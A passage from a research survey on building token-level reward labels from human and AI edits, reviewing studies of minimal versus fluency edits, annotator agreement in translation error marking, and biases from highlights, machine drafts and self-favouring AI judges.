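The original sentences were the same throughout, so changing the instruction alone doubled the experts' edits and cut their exact agreement by more than half. Even the higher agreement was modest, and in about half the cases where the experts agreed exactly, both had left the sentence unchanged.

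Crowd workers' fluency edits ranked above experts' minimal edits when other crowd workers judged the versions for grammar and faithfulness to the original meaning. The minimal edits give cleaner labels, but they produce worse sentences.

Rewards made from edits usually need both accurate penalties and a good example for the model to learn from, so asking for fewer changes may improve the penalties but weaken the example. A developer could avoid this conflict by collecting a minimal repair for the labels and a free rewrite as the example, though this would require a second edit.

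Minimal and fluency edits also occur together. *JFLEG* (2017), a collection of corrections made for fluency, defines a minimal edit as a small change to one or two tokens that fixes an immediate grammatical error. In its analysis, 69 per cent of the corrections contained a minimal edit, 25 per cent a fluency edit and 17 per cent both. BAD tags made from such corrections would mix the two kinds of edit.

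Language models tend to edit for fluency, but strict instructions against this can make them leave errors uncorrected. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) first asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to correct the errors. Of its edits, 45.3 per cent matched the reference corrections (precision), and it made 46.9 per cent of the reference corrections (recall). When the prompt insisted on minimal edits and banned paraphrasing, precision rose to 56.4 per cent but recall fell to 27.6 per cent. If word labels were derived from these edits, the stricter prompt would lead to fewer correct words being labelled BAD but more errors being labelled OK.

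*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that standard grammar benchmarks count a wrong correction as worse than a missed error. Similarly, penalizing a correct token may do more harm than failing to penalize a wrong one, but only if the reward method treats words the edit keeps as neutral.

Better prompts can do a good deal to reduce unnecessary edits. Karpo and Chernodub gave Gemini 3.1-Pro a detailed list of what to fix and what to leave alone, and had it correct 15 sentences at a time. On a standard test set, 82.3 per cent of its edits matched the reference, about the same as for the best single model trained for the task. Larger batches generally made models edit less. Gemini left 33.8 per cent of sentences untouched when it received one at a time, and 50.5 per cent when it received 120. The sentences also became less fluent with larger batches, because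 the models left more awkward wording in place.

### Can the labels be made smaller?

Developers can train an editor to change less. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward for each working repair, minus any excess editing beyond the smallest known repair. The average excess was 0.189 when they rewarded correctness alone and 0.050 with the combined reward, which also slightly increased the number of working repairs. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) also reports more precise repairs from a reward that accounts for edit size. Zhu and colleagues' reward requires a test of success and a known smallest repair, and prose rarely has either.

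Other remedies work on the edits after someone has made them, for example by grouping linked edits. In *Qualitative analysis of post-editing for high quality machine translation*, Blain, Senellart and Schwenk (2011) proposed counting post-editing actions instead of separate word changes. The three changes to the French sentence would then count as one action, choosing a different noun, because the changes to the article and participle follow from it. They estimated that applying actions throughout a text and automatically making the changes that follow could save more than 35 per cent of the remaining editing effort.

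For rewards, a group of related changes could share one penalty, or the word that caused the other changes could receive the whole penalty. A program can check grammatical agreement by rule, but linking the "iron" in the list to "magnetic field" in the last sentence requires understanding the subject. Grouping also becomes unreliable once the editor has rewritten most of a passage.

Another remedy is to undo each edit and see whether the text gets worse. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses a version of this for code, searching within each successful fix for the smallest set of edits that still passes the tests. In prose, this method can give the wrong answer when one edit depends on another. If an editor replaces a masculine French noun with "bordure" and changes "le" to "la" to match, restoring only "le" makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the change to "la" looks necessary even though the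 original sentence was fine.

*Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) deals with this by using Shapley values, which consider each edit in combination with the others. Suppose a scorer rates four versions of the answer about the Earth's crust. The scores here are invented:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
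| Only the list corrected | 6 |
| Only the last sentence rewritten | −2 |
| Both changed | 8 |

Undoing the list correction in the fully edited answer lowers the score by 10 points, and undoing the rewritten sentence lowers it by 2, so both edits look useful. A Shapley value averages an edit's effect over every order in which the edits could be made. The list correction adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 8. The rewrite subtracts 2 points if it comes first and adds 2 if it comes second, an average of 0, so the list correction gets all the credit, as it should. In the French example, the values for the three changes would add up to zero if the scorer gave both sentences the same score.

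The number of combinations doubles with each edit, reaching 1,024 with ten edits, so the method estimates the values from a sample. It also needs a scorer that detects the error. Perplexity often doesn't, and averaging many poor scores wouldn't help.

The editor would avoid some of this work by fixing one fault per pass and returning the text before looking for another. In the answer about the crust, the first pass would correct the list. The last sentence would become a problem only after that correction, so a labeller could avoid penalizing its words in the original answer. This works best when fixing one fault neither creates nor removes work on another.

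Repeated passes don't keep edits minimal by themselves. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models that revised their repairs over several rounds produced more working programs, but their precision didn't improve. Even Claude Code, a coding agent with access to the tests and their results, had a precision of only about 50 per cent. Each pass would need its own limit on the size of the edit.

Asking for several repairs has the most direct evidence behind it. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that recurred often enough. They reasoned that there are few ways to make a necessary correction, while stylistic rewrites vary from one attempt to the next. On web text with few errors, they kept an edit by Gemma 2 only if it appeared in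 all eight versions. The share of its edits that matched the reference rose from 29.4 to 40.8 per cent, but the share of reference corrections that it made fell from 63.9 to 52.1 per cent.

A vote can discard a real error when several repairs are equally good. If four versions have "Some families" and four have "Some family members", neither edit is unanimous and "family" keeps its OK label. A labeller could avoid this by voting first on whether a passage needs any change and choosing the repair later. Voting also can't filter out an unnecessary edit that appears in all eight versions, as happens when an editor always replaces the same acceptable word.

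## How far do editors and annotators agree?

Eight corrections from one model show how consistent that model is with itself, but not whether another competent editor would change the same words. To find that out, researchers give several people the same translation and compare their edits or marks. They mostly use four measures:

- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative when annotators systematically contradict each other. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.667 don't support even tentative conclusions.
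- Cohen's kappa has a similar scale but compares two annotators at a time.
- Pairwise F1 is twice the number of words that both people marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked. If one person marks 10 words and another marks 20, with 6 in common, F1 is 12/30, or 0.4.
- Average precision measures how well a ranking of words, from most to least suspicious, puts the words an editor changed near the top. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of words changed.

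### Six editors of the same text

*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares professional translators' corrections to machine translations of English social media posts and biomedical abstracts, with six translators each for Italian and Dutch. It leaves out edits by others who worked on the same texts with suspected errors highlighted, because the highlights influence what people change.

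They then measured how well one editor's changes predicted another's:

| Predictor of an editor's changes | Average precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Least similar colleague | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Average colleague | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Most similar colleague | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| XCOMET-XXL, a trained error detector | 0.33 | 0.37 |

An F1 of 0.41 means that if two editors change the same number of words, about four in ten of each editor's changes are on words that the other also changed. The random F1 looks high because a predictor with no information does best by marking every word, which finds all the changes. Average precision slightly disadvantages the human editors because their changed words all tie for first place, while the detector can rank words by confidence. On both measures together, the detector was about as good as another editor.

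Editors disagree partly because some change more than others. The Italian editors changed between 6 and 22 per cent of the tokens, and the Dutch ones between 7 and 34 per cent. Even if the heaviest Dutch editor had changed every token that the lightest one did, their F1 could not exceed 2 × 7/(7 + 34), or 0.34. The same calculation for every pair of editors gives an average limit of about 0.7 in both languages. The actual averages were 0.39 for Italian and 0.43 for Dutch, so roughly half of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from editors changing different amounts, and the rest from their changing different words.

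In one English sentence, the writer asks why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. The Italian output had a literal translation of the idiom, and all six editors changed part of the phrase. One used an Italian idiom about somersaults, and another wrote about "further and superfluous steps". A third gave the sentence a new opening, "And so I ask myself", and changed "people" to "iPhone users". The Italian for "people" is therefore tagged BAD in one of the six sets, and the word for "so" is tagged BAD in two.

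The choice of editor also affects which automatic labeller looks best. When Sarti and colleagues judged the labellers against one editor, the better ones had largely overlapping margins of error, so another editor could have produced a different ranking. Adding more editors made the labellers easier to tell apart.

### People who only mark errors

Direct annotation avoids the differences that come from rewriting, but annotators still disagree a good deal. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured pairwise F1 between human annotators on three datasets. The first, from WMT 2023, covers English–German and Chinese–English, with three independent annotations of each segment. The second consists of web pages in 70 language pairs, each annotated twice, and the third is WMT's ESA data from 2025.

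| What two people agree on | WMT 2023, MQM | 70 language pairs, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping spans | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Individual characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Segments without errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The first row uses a lenient measure, since two spans count as overlapping if they share a single character. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports a similar figure for human annotators, 45.5 out of 100, under a newer way of matching spans. The 0.10 for error-free segments is partly due to their length. The English segments in the WMT 2023 data average 144 words, and one disputed minor error is enough to make two annotators disagree about the whole segment.

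Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had the same ten people, mostly translation students, mark errors in some German translations of TED talks and correct others. They compared the share of words that each person marked or changed in a sentence. Alpha between people was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. When people repeated the same sentences later, their agreement with themselves was 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for corrections. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the Italian and Dutch editors, because the texts and units differ.

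This is weaker evidence for edits than it looks, because the measure covers only how much people changed. Two editors who each rewrite a different third of a sentence agree perfectly by this measure. The participants also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. They left 26 per cent of sentences unmarked, but only 0.3 per cent unedited.

Annotators can agree more about which words are wrong than about how much of a sentence is wrong. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark wrong words in the same 43 sentences from software documentation. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.466 on individual tokens and 0.306 on the share of each sentence marked, which the study used as a measure of overall quality. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) also found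 higher agreement on spans than on whole segments in six datasets, but it used alpha for spans and kappa for segments, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

This is mildly encouraging for developers of dense rewards, since people don't necessarily find it harder to locate errors than to judge a whole output. But 43 sentences is a small sample, and 0.466 is still well below 0.667.

### Language models as annotators

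Almaghout and colleagues also tested four language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. On the WMT 2023 data, the models' span F1 with people was 0.39 to 0.44, compared with 0.51 among people. The gap was wider for minor errors, where the models' F1 with people was 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 among people.

Gemini did better on the 70 language pairs. Its span F1 with people was 0.33, close to the 0.36 between people, and it did slightly better than people on major errors. On overall MQM scores, it agreed with people significantly more than they agreed with each other in 25 pairs, and significantly less in 7. However, 20 of those 25 pairs did not include English, and people agreed least on such pairs, so Gemini had a lower standard to beat.

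A model can also be consistent and wrong. In the WMT 2025 data, about 60 per cent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, which both human annotators and models were instructed to score as zero. The humans did so, and their alpha was above 0.9. The models consistently gave high scores, so their alpha with the humans was negative. More annotations from the same models would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

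None of the four was among the best models available by late 2026. Another model, GPT-5.2, reached an average span F1 of 0.55 with a human annotator in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test on translated benchmark questions. Their span boundaries differed, and sometimes only one of them marked an error.

Marking errors also caused a technical problem that editing avoids. At least 80 per cent of the character positions that Almaghout's four models gave did not match the text they quoted, so the researchers had to search for each quotation. A program can find the changes in an edited version automatically.

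### Missed errors and different standards

Some disagreement arises because annotators miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review existing error marks without knowing who had made them. Translators reviewing their own marks kept 81 to 83 per cent unchanged, depending on the language pair, but added 30 to 41 new marks for every 100 original ones.

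Annotators who reviewed a colleague's marks kept 62 to 67 per cent unchanged and deleted only 21 to 25 per cent. But the character F1 between people who had worked independently was only 0.31 to 0.35. Many marks made by only one person were therefore probably errors that the other had missed but would have accepted. Reviewers may also have been too trusting. When Riley and colleagues added false marks for major errors, reviewers left 13 per cent of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 per cent in English–German. When both sets of marks had been reviewed, character F1 rose to between 0.36 and 0.39, so most of the disagreement remained.

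Annotators also differ in how bad something has to be before they mark it. Under the MQM scoring scheme that Freitag and colleagues tested, trained annotators with similar workloads gave average penalties up to 20 per cent above or below the group's mean for English–German, and up to 30 per cent for Chinese–English. Differences between groups can be larger. In tests of ESA by Kocmi and colleagues, one group marked 0.45 errors per segment and another marked more than twice as many. Berger and colleagues discussed the first round of marking with their three translators before the main annotation. Two of the translators then marked about half the share of words they had marked before, while the third marked slightly more, though by then each had different sentences.

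Annotators agree more on whether a translation contains an error than on how severe the error is. *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.67 for whether there was an error, 0.51 for its type and 0.37 for its severity. When one output turned "Scared me to death" into "Scared the baby to death", one annotator rated the error minor and the other rated it major.

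Annotators can agree less when translations are better. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) had two people annotate English–Croatian output from three systems. Kappa on whether a sentence contained any error fell from 0.80 for the weakest system to 0.67 for the next and 0.51 for the best. Klubička and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors were subtler and more debatable. If that holds for language models in general, editors will agree less as the models improve.

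### Different boundaries and different good answers

Two people can notice the same problem and mark different words. In *LQM* (2026), F1 on 377 items was 0.82 when spans only had to overlap, but 0.44 when their boundaries had to match exactly. *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, by Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, gives a Spanish example with "había sido" ("had been") where it should have "había ido" ("had gone"). One annotator marked only "sido", while another marked both words, even though the instructions asked for the shortest span that contained the error. When labels come from edits, a program sets the boundary by comparing the text before and after editing. Here it would tag only "sido" as BAD, because "había" stays the same.

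Other disagreements remain even when everyone is careful, because a text can have several good corrections, such as "Some families" and "Some family members". The same Spanish sentence has "Es" ("is") where the English has "You're". Lommel and colleagues explain that it could be corrected to the informal "Eres" or the formal "Usted es". If capitalization is ignored, only "Eres" makes "Es" BAD, because "Usted es" keeps the word. Two of the three annotators missed this error, so disagreement over a single sentence can have several causes.

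Popović (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how the overlap between two annotators' marks varied with the type of problem. The texts were English user reviews translated into Croatian and Serbian, and the annotators marked errors of meaning:

| Problem | Overlap between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Word left untranslated | 83.5% |
| Ambiguous word | 75.2% |
| Phrase that needed rewording | 68.4% |
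| Negation | 63.4% |
| Omission | 34.7% |
| No identifiable problem | 19.7% |

The last row covers personal preferences and correct words inside overlong spans, which together made up about a quarter of all marked words. Popović argues that clearer instructions could easily improve agreement on omissions and verb forms, but that some disagreement over negation and relative clauses is inherent. A problem with negation can affect a whole sentence, and there may be no single right set of words to mark.

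### What can more annotators fix?

Adding annotators reduces missed errors only if the labeller combines their marks well. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a certain error, independently of the others. At least one of three people will notice it 78 per cent of the time, but a majority will notice it only 35 per cent of the time, which is less often than one person working alone. Majority voting helps only when each person is more likely than not to find the error. Keeping every mark catches more errors but also keeps every false alarm, so someone has to review the marks, as Riley's translators did.

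Adding annotators evens out individual differences in strictness, but it doesn't change the overall standard they share if they all have the same training. A larger version of Kocmi's first group would presumably still have marked about 0.45 errors per segment. A developer has to decide how strict the labels should be and write instructions to match. Discussion can help too. *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that agreement improved notably after annotators talked through their differences.

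When annotators mark different boundaries for an error, adding more annotators shows which words most people include and which words at the edges are uncertain. More annotators can't settle which of several good corrections to choose, but they can confirm that a phrase needs correcting, as all six translators did with "jump through extra hoops".

### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest alternative to OK or BAD labels is the fraction of editors who changed a word. Sarti and colleagues used the number of editors who changed each word as a graded label. With six editors, a token's reward could similarly be −1 if all of them changed it and about −0.17 if only one did.

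Even a few editors make the share much more precise. If a share *p* of all competent editors would change a word, the standard error with *n* editors is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

If half of all editors would change a word, the standard error of the share estimated from a sample of editors is 0.5 with one editor, 0.2 with six and 0.1 with 25. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first few editors.

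Automatic uncertainty estimates may approximate these shares. One method in Sarti's tests runs the translation model ten times with random parts switched off, then measures how much the model's confidence in each token varies. As the number of editors grew, this method's correlation with the edit counts rose more steeply than that of the other strong methods. This suggests that a model's uncertainty partly reflects where people disagree.

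Vote shares, like TLCR's rewards, don't show how serious an error is. A share can also be low because editors fixed the same error in different ways, even if none of them doubted it was an error. The vote on one model's eight corrections has the same problem. If half the editors change "Es" to "Eres" and half change it to "Usted es", "Es" gets a share of only 0.5, even though they all corrected the error.

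Consensus spans are regions that several annotators marked, even if their boundaries differ, so they address the second weakness. They are less useful for missed errors. In *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a system for finding errors in Arabic translations, agreement between models was not enough by itself to separate correct spans from false ones. Extending the submitted spans to include text marked by at least two other systems lowered the score slightly, from 0.498 to 0.495. Consensus also could not recover errors that none of the systems had marked.

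A third option is to keep a separate set of labels for each annotator. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys models that learn from these labels. A reward model could learn to predict each editor's changes and penalise a token only when it predicts that several editors would change it. It could also learn which choices go together, for example that editors who write "Usted" keep "es", which a vote share doesn't record. Each editor would have to label enough text for the model to learn their habits.

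### What can one editor's labels support?

One post-edited version per text can be enough to compare systems over a large sample. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) compared nine systems' French translations of 6,028 English segments with one post-edited version per segment. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an average edit rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the next best, and the margin of error was under half a percentage point for both.

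Even with a large sample, the comparison favours whichever of the nine translations the post-editors chose to start from. Marmonier and colleagues still consider the edit rates meaningful because the post-editors could see all nine and often borrowed from the others.

One editor's correction can also support a preference between whole answers. Six editors may produce six different corrections that all improve on the original, so their disagreement over words doesn't make any of those preferences wrong. This may be one reason edited pairs were useful in most of the reward experiments even when the token-level signal added little.

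Penalizing an individual token requires stronger evidence than one editor's change. In the Italian and Dutch texts, a second editor would often have kept a token that the first changed. One editor's changes did predict another's better than chance, but a single change is still weak evidence that the token is wrong. An OK tag from one editor is also weak evidence that the token is right, which is another reason to treat kept tokens as neutral.

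Collecting more text from the same editor shows that editor's habits more accurately, but not what other editors would do. Dividing the texts among several editors lets a reward model learn something closer to their average, even if each text has only one edited version. All the editors still need to edit some of the same texts, or the developer can't measure agreement or notice that one editor is unusually strict. Berger and colleagues did this for error marking, giving all the translators the same 50 sentences first and then giving each a separate set of 500.

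## What biases an editor, human or AI?

Adding editors can't remove a bias they all share. If a misleading highlight leads every translator to change the same correct word, or one model rewrites thousands of answers in its own style, the labels will be consistent but wrong.

### Highlights and what translators change

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether highlighting suspected errors affects what professional translators edit. They recruited 42 translators, half for English–Italian and half for English–Dutch. In the main experiment, 12 per language corrected the same machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Three worked in each of four conditions:

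- no highlights;
- highlights from the error detector XCOMET-XXL;
- highlights where the translation model itself was uncertain;
- consensus highlights, on text that at least two of three other translators had changed.

The Italian translators who saw no highlights changed 5 per cent of the text, while those who saw them changed 12 to 16 per cent. The Dutch translators changed more without highlights (14 per cent) than with them (9 to 11 per cent). Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may be involved. But each figure comes from only three people, and translators given no highlights can differ from one another by more than this, so some of the gap may be due to who was in each group.

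A translator who changes a highlighted word may have found an error or just followed the highlight. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues took the highlights that one group had seen and checked how often the group without highlights had changed the same passages. The table shows the result for the consensus highlights. The figures for other text were calculated from the published percentages and ratios.

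| | Highlighted text changed | Other text changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, highlights visible | 37% | 8% | 4.6 |
| Italian, highlights projected | 18% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Dutch, highlights visible | 26% | 6% | 4.3 |
| Dutch, highlights projected | 28% | 11% | 2.6 |

Even translators who saw no highlights changed the passages highlighted for others much more often than the rest of the text, so the highlights marked text that editors tend to change anyway. With random highlights, the ratio between the two edit rates was only 1.2 for Italian and 1.1 for Dutch.

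Translators who saw the highlights also edited differently from those who didn't. In Italian, they changed twice as much of the highlighted text and more than twice as much of the other text, as if the highlights had made them readier to edit in general. In Dutch, they changed about the same share of the highlighted text but only about half as much of the other text. If the highlights caused these differences, they could add false BAD labels in Italian and false OK labels in Dutch.

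More editing did not reliably lead to fewer errors. Other translators marked the remaining errors in 148 of the segments. The Italian translators who worked without highlights left 19 major errors on average. Those with uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much and left 42, and those with XCOMET's highlights edited three times as much and left 28. Only the group with consensus highlights did clearly better, leaving 6. A program that derived tags from these edits would have produced the most BAD tags from the XCOMET group, although that group left more major errors than the consensus group.

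Sarti and colleagues had also planted 13 serious errors in each language before making the highlights, such as swapped numbers, a missing negation and wrong acronyms. Translators without highlights changed 44 per cent of them, compared with 60 to 63 per cent for those with highlights. The 56 per cent left unchanged would have become false OKs. The four wrong acronyms were especially hard to notice, and the six translators without highlights made only one correction in 24 opportunities.

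A highlight didn't guarantee a correction either. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators changed only 60 per cent of them. A missing highlight may also make translators less alert, though the evidence is slight. XCOMET missed one piece of added text in both languages. All six unaided translators corrected it, but only three of the six with XCOMET's highlights did. However, on two other errors that XCOMET missed in both languages, the translators with its highlights did better than the unaided ones.

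Most of the translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing, so a developer can't rule out this kind of bias by asking the editors.

### Correcting marks that a machine has made

Pre-filled marks can influence direct annotation in a similar way. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark errors in English–German translations before professional translators saw them. The translators removed, moved or added marks, then scored each segment.

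People finished with 1.63 error spans per segment when they started from marked text, compared with 0.45 when they started from unmarked text. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but the time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52, so most of the drop in time per error came from the larger number of marks.

GPT-4 had supplied 1.51 marks per segment, close to the final count, which suggests that the translators mostly accepted its work. To test whether they were still reading, Zouhar and colleagues garbled a phrase in 12 of every 100 segments and made sure that GPT-4's marks did not cover it. Translators with pre-filled marks found 71 per cent of these phrases, compared with 56 per cent for those without. They also became more sceptical after meeting one, accepting 73 per cent of GPT-4's marks in the next document, down from 84 per cent in the document before.

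This is good evidence against blind acceptance, but the test was easy. One garbled sentence read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", which is much easier to notice than a wrong acronym in a medical abstract.

The pre-filled marks also lowered the average translation score from 81.8 to 76.7. People working without them may have overlooked real errors, or seeing so many marks may have made annotators harsher. Agreement between annotators can't show which explanation is right. When scores were computed from the marks, the correlation between two annotators rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but two people who start from the same marks will tend to agree even where those marks are wrong.

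Riley and colleagues gave translators pre-filled error marks from two automatic systems that marked too little, since people working alone had found 2.7 times as many errors. The translators kept just under half of the automatic marks unchanged and deleted a quarter or slightly more. They also added 174 to 202 new marks for every 100 they received, which brought the total to roughly what people found alone. Starting from the automatic marks saved 12 per cent of the time for Chinese–English and 2 per cent for English–German.

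The reviewers evidently looked beyond the sparse marks. Their own marks also agreed slightly better with a carefully reviewed set of human marks than annotations made from scratch did.

Some reviewers accepted many more of the researchers' planted false marks than others did. The median reviewer left 9 per cent of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 14 per cent in English–German, but one English–German reviewer left 79 per cent unchanged. A few planted marks per person would be enough to identify such a reviewer.

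Reviewers who trust unmarked text would also miss the errors the model missed. In the WMT 2023 data that Almaghout and colleagues used, the span F1 for punctuation errors was 0.28 between people, but no higher than 0.06 between people and any of four language models. Labels based on those models' marks could easily include too few small errors.

### How the draft influences its editor

Even without highlights or marks, a post-editor starts from the machine's wording. *Post-editese* (2019) compared post-edited translations with translations made from scratch in five language directions. The post-edited ones had a less varied vocabulary and kept traces of the machine's sentence patterns. The study's explanation is that the machine's draft primes the editor, who improves it but stays closer to it than someone translating from scratch would.

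The effect also appears outside translation. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, some from scratch and some by editing a language model's draft. On an automatic measure of style, editing moved the drafts towards each person's own writing, but the edited texts were still about 1.4 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the writer's. The writers nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone.

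A kept word therefore shows only that the editor was willing to leave it. An OK tag is still correct if the word is good but not the one the editor would have chosen, since the tag is supposed to accept any good wording. But editors also leave errors in place, as the planted acronyms showed, and those words are wrongly tagged OK. Reward methods that use the edited answer as an example to imitate have a further problem, because it still contains much of the original model's style.

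Editors can also change text that was already good. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) gave post-editors a human reference translation as well as machine output. It used ChrF, a score based on shared character sequences, to measure how much of the text survived editing. A score of 1 means nothing changed. The human translation scored 0.90 and the machine translations averaged 0.75. Some of the changes to the human translation may have been real corrections, but probably not all of them were.

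### AI editors and their own style

Language models seem less biased than people towards keeping a draft's wording. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had models revise literary translations. DeepSeek-V3's translations scored 85.7 out of 100 with an automatic judge. When Qwen2.5-14B, a much weaker translator, revised them, the score fell to 75.9. Qwen's own translations scored 64.8, so its edits lowered DeepSeek's score about halfway to its own. Tags derived from those edits would have marked much of DeepSeek's better wording as BAD.

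Methods that make rewards from edits usually use an editor stronger than the model whose output it edits, which is safer. DeepSeek's revision raised the score of Qwen's translations from 64.8 to 83.1. But even strong editors improved style more reliably than meaning. When professional translators compared DeepSeek's translations with its revisions of them, they preferred the revision's fluency in 97.5 per cent of comparisons and its accuracy in 76 per cent, leaving out ties. In a larger human evaluation of four models, revision raised the scores for style and terminology by 4 to 7 points, while accuracy fell slightly for three.

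Tan and colleagues conclude that the models were moving text towards what they prefer to write, not finding and repairing errors. They also found that a model's uncertainty about a word predicted whether it would change that word no better than chance. This is weaker evidence, because a model can be confident about a mistake. The models were also instructed to produce a better translation rather than the smallest repair, so the reward methods, which mostly call for minimal edits, may get more targeted changes.

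*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar difference in essays. It measured how far a revision shifted the mix of words, with 0 meaning no shift. Human revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3, while GPT-5-mini's averaged nearly three times as much. But the people were revising their own essays, and may have changed them less than they would someone else's.

### Changes made because someone asked

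Asking for edits can also produce unnecessary ones. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's translations already scored 90.0. When asked to improve them one segment at a time, the model changed 28 per cent of the words and raised the score by 1.3 points.

GPT-4o edited the same text more or less depending on how it was asked. It changed 18 per cent of its translations when it revised them segment by segment, but only 1 per cent when it revised the whole document at once. Because the draft was the same, its errors can't explain the difference. Asking about a segment separately probably makes the model more likely to change it. If so, a developer who sends an AI editor short passages will get more BAD tags than one who sends long ones.

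*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared human and AI editors on the same drafts, written by professional translators in 54 languages and regional varieties. Human post-editors changed 52 per cent of the segments. Six language models changed between 87 and 99 per cent, although their instructions referred only to quality and improvement.

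The models were also slightly more likely to change a free or idiomatic translation, while human editors were slightly more likely to change a literal one. Every model version tested showed this tendency, but the correlations were tiny, about 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models, so they explain almost nothing about why a particular segment changed. A much bigger problem for labels is that the models rewrite almost everything, which gives little information about where the errors are.

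### When the editor's relatives are the judges

An editor's taste matters more if a related model also judges the result. In Xu and colleagues' *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Claude 2 edited the training answers and Claude judged the trained models. A model that had learned to write more like Claude could have won more comparisons without becoming more helpful.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes this problem in general terms. One model generates training data, a second model learns from it, and a third judges the second. If the first and third are related, the judge may score the second higher than an unrelated judge of similar ability would.

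Favouritism is difficult to measure because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted "gold" judgement of each answer from the score a model gives its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusts for quality, and still finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude and GPT models favoured other models from the same family too. Claude-v2 showed almost no preference for its own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

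More recent results are also mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma's judge preferred its own model family 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did, and LLaMA's did so 2.6 points more often, but Qwen's preferred its own family 2.8 points less often. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more consistent bias in medical question answering, where every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it.

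Favouritism of a few points could account for much of the gain Xu and colleagues got from training on Claude's edits. It is less likely to explain the extra gain from token-level rewards, because both models in that comparison were trained on the same edits and Claude's taste should have helped them about equally.

Their reward model identified the better answer 85.2 per cent of the time after training on edited pairs, compared with 58.2 per cent after training on the original ones. If the test pairs also contained Claude's edits, the model could have scored well by recognising Claude's style.

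TLCR also used GPT-4 as both editor and judge, but favouritism can't explain its main results. Training on GPT-4's revisions without token labels lowered the score GPT-4 gave, and human annotators, like GPT-4, ranked the full method first.

### Checks for bias

A developer can measure how much highlights or pre-filled marks change the labels by hiding them from some editors and then comparing those editors' changes with where the marks would have been, as Sarti and colleagues did. It helps to have each editor work both with and without the marks, because otherwise one editor's strictness can be mistaken for an effect of the marks. *QE4PE* included a final round without highlights for this purpose.

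An AI editor has no exact equivalent of an unaided condition, because asking it to edit already prompts it to make changes. The developer could instead vary the request, either by first asking whether a passage needs any correction or by sending the same passage alone and as part of a longer text. Edits that appear under only one version of the request are weaker evidence of an error.

Planted errors measure what editors miss. They need to be as hard to notice as the real errors, or the test will make editors look better than they are. Some should fall outside the highlights, because over-reliance on the highlights would do the most harm there. False highlights planted on correct words identify reviewers who accept highlights without checking them.

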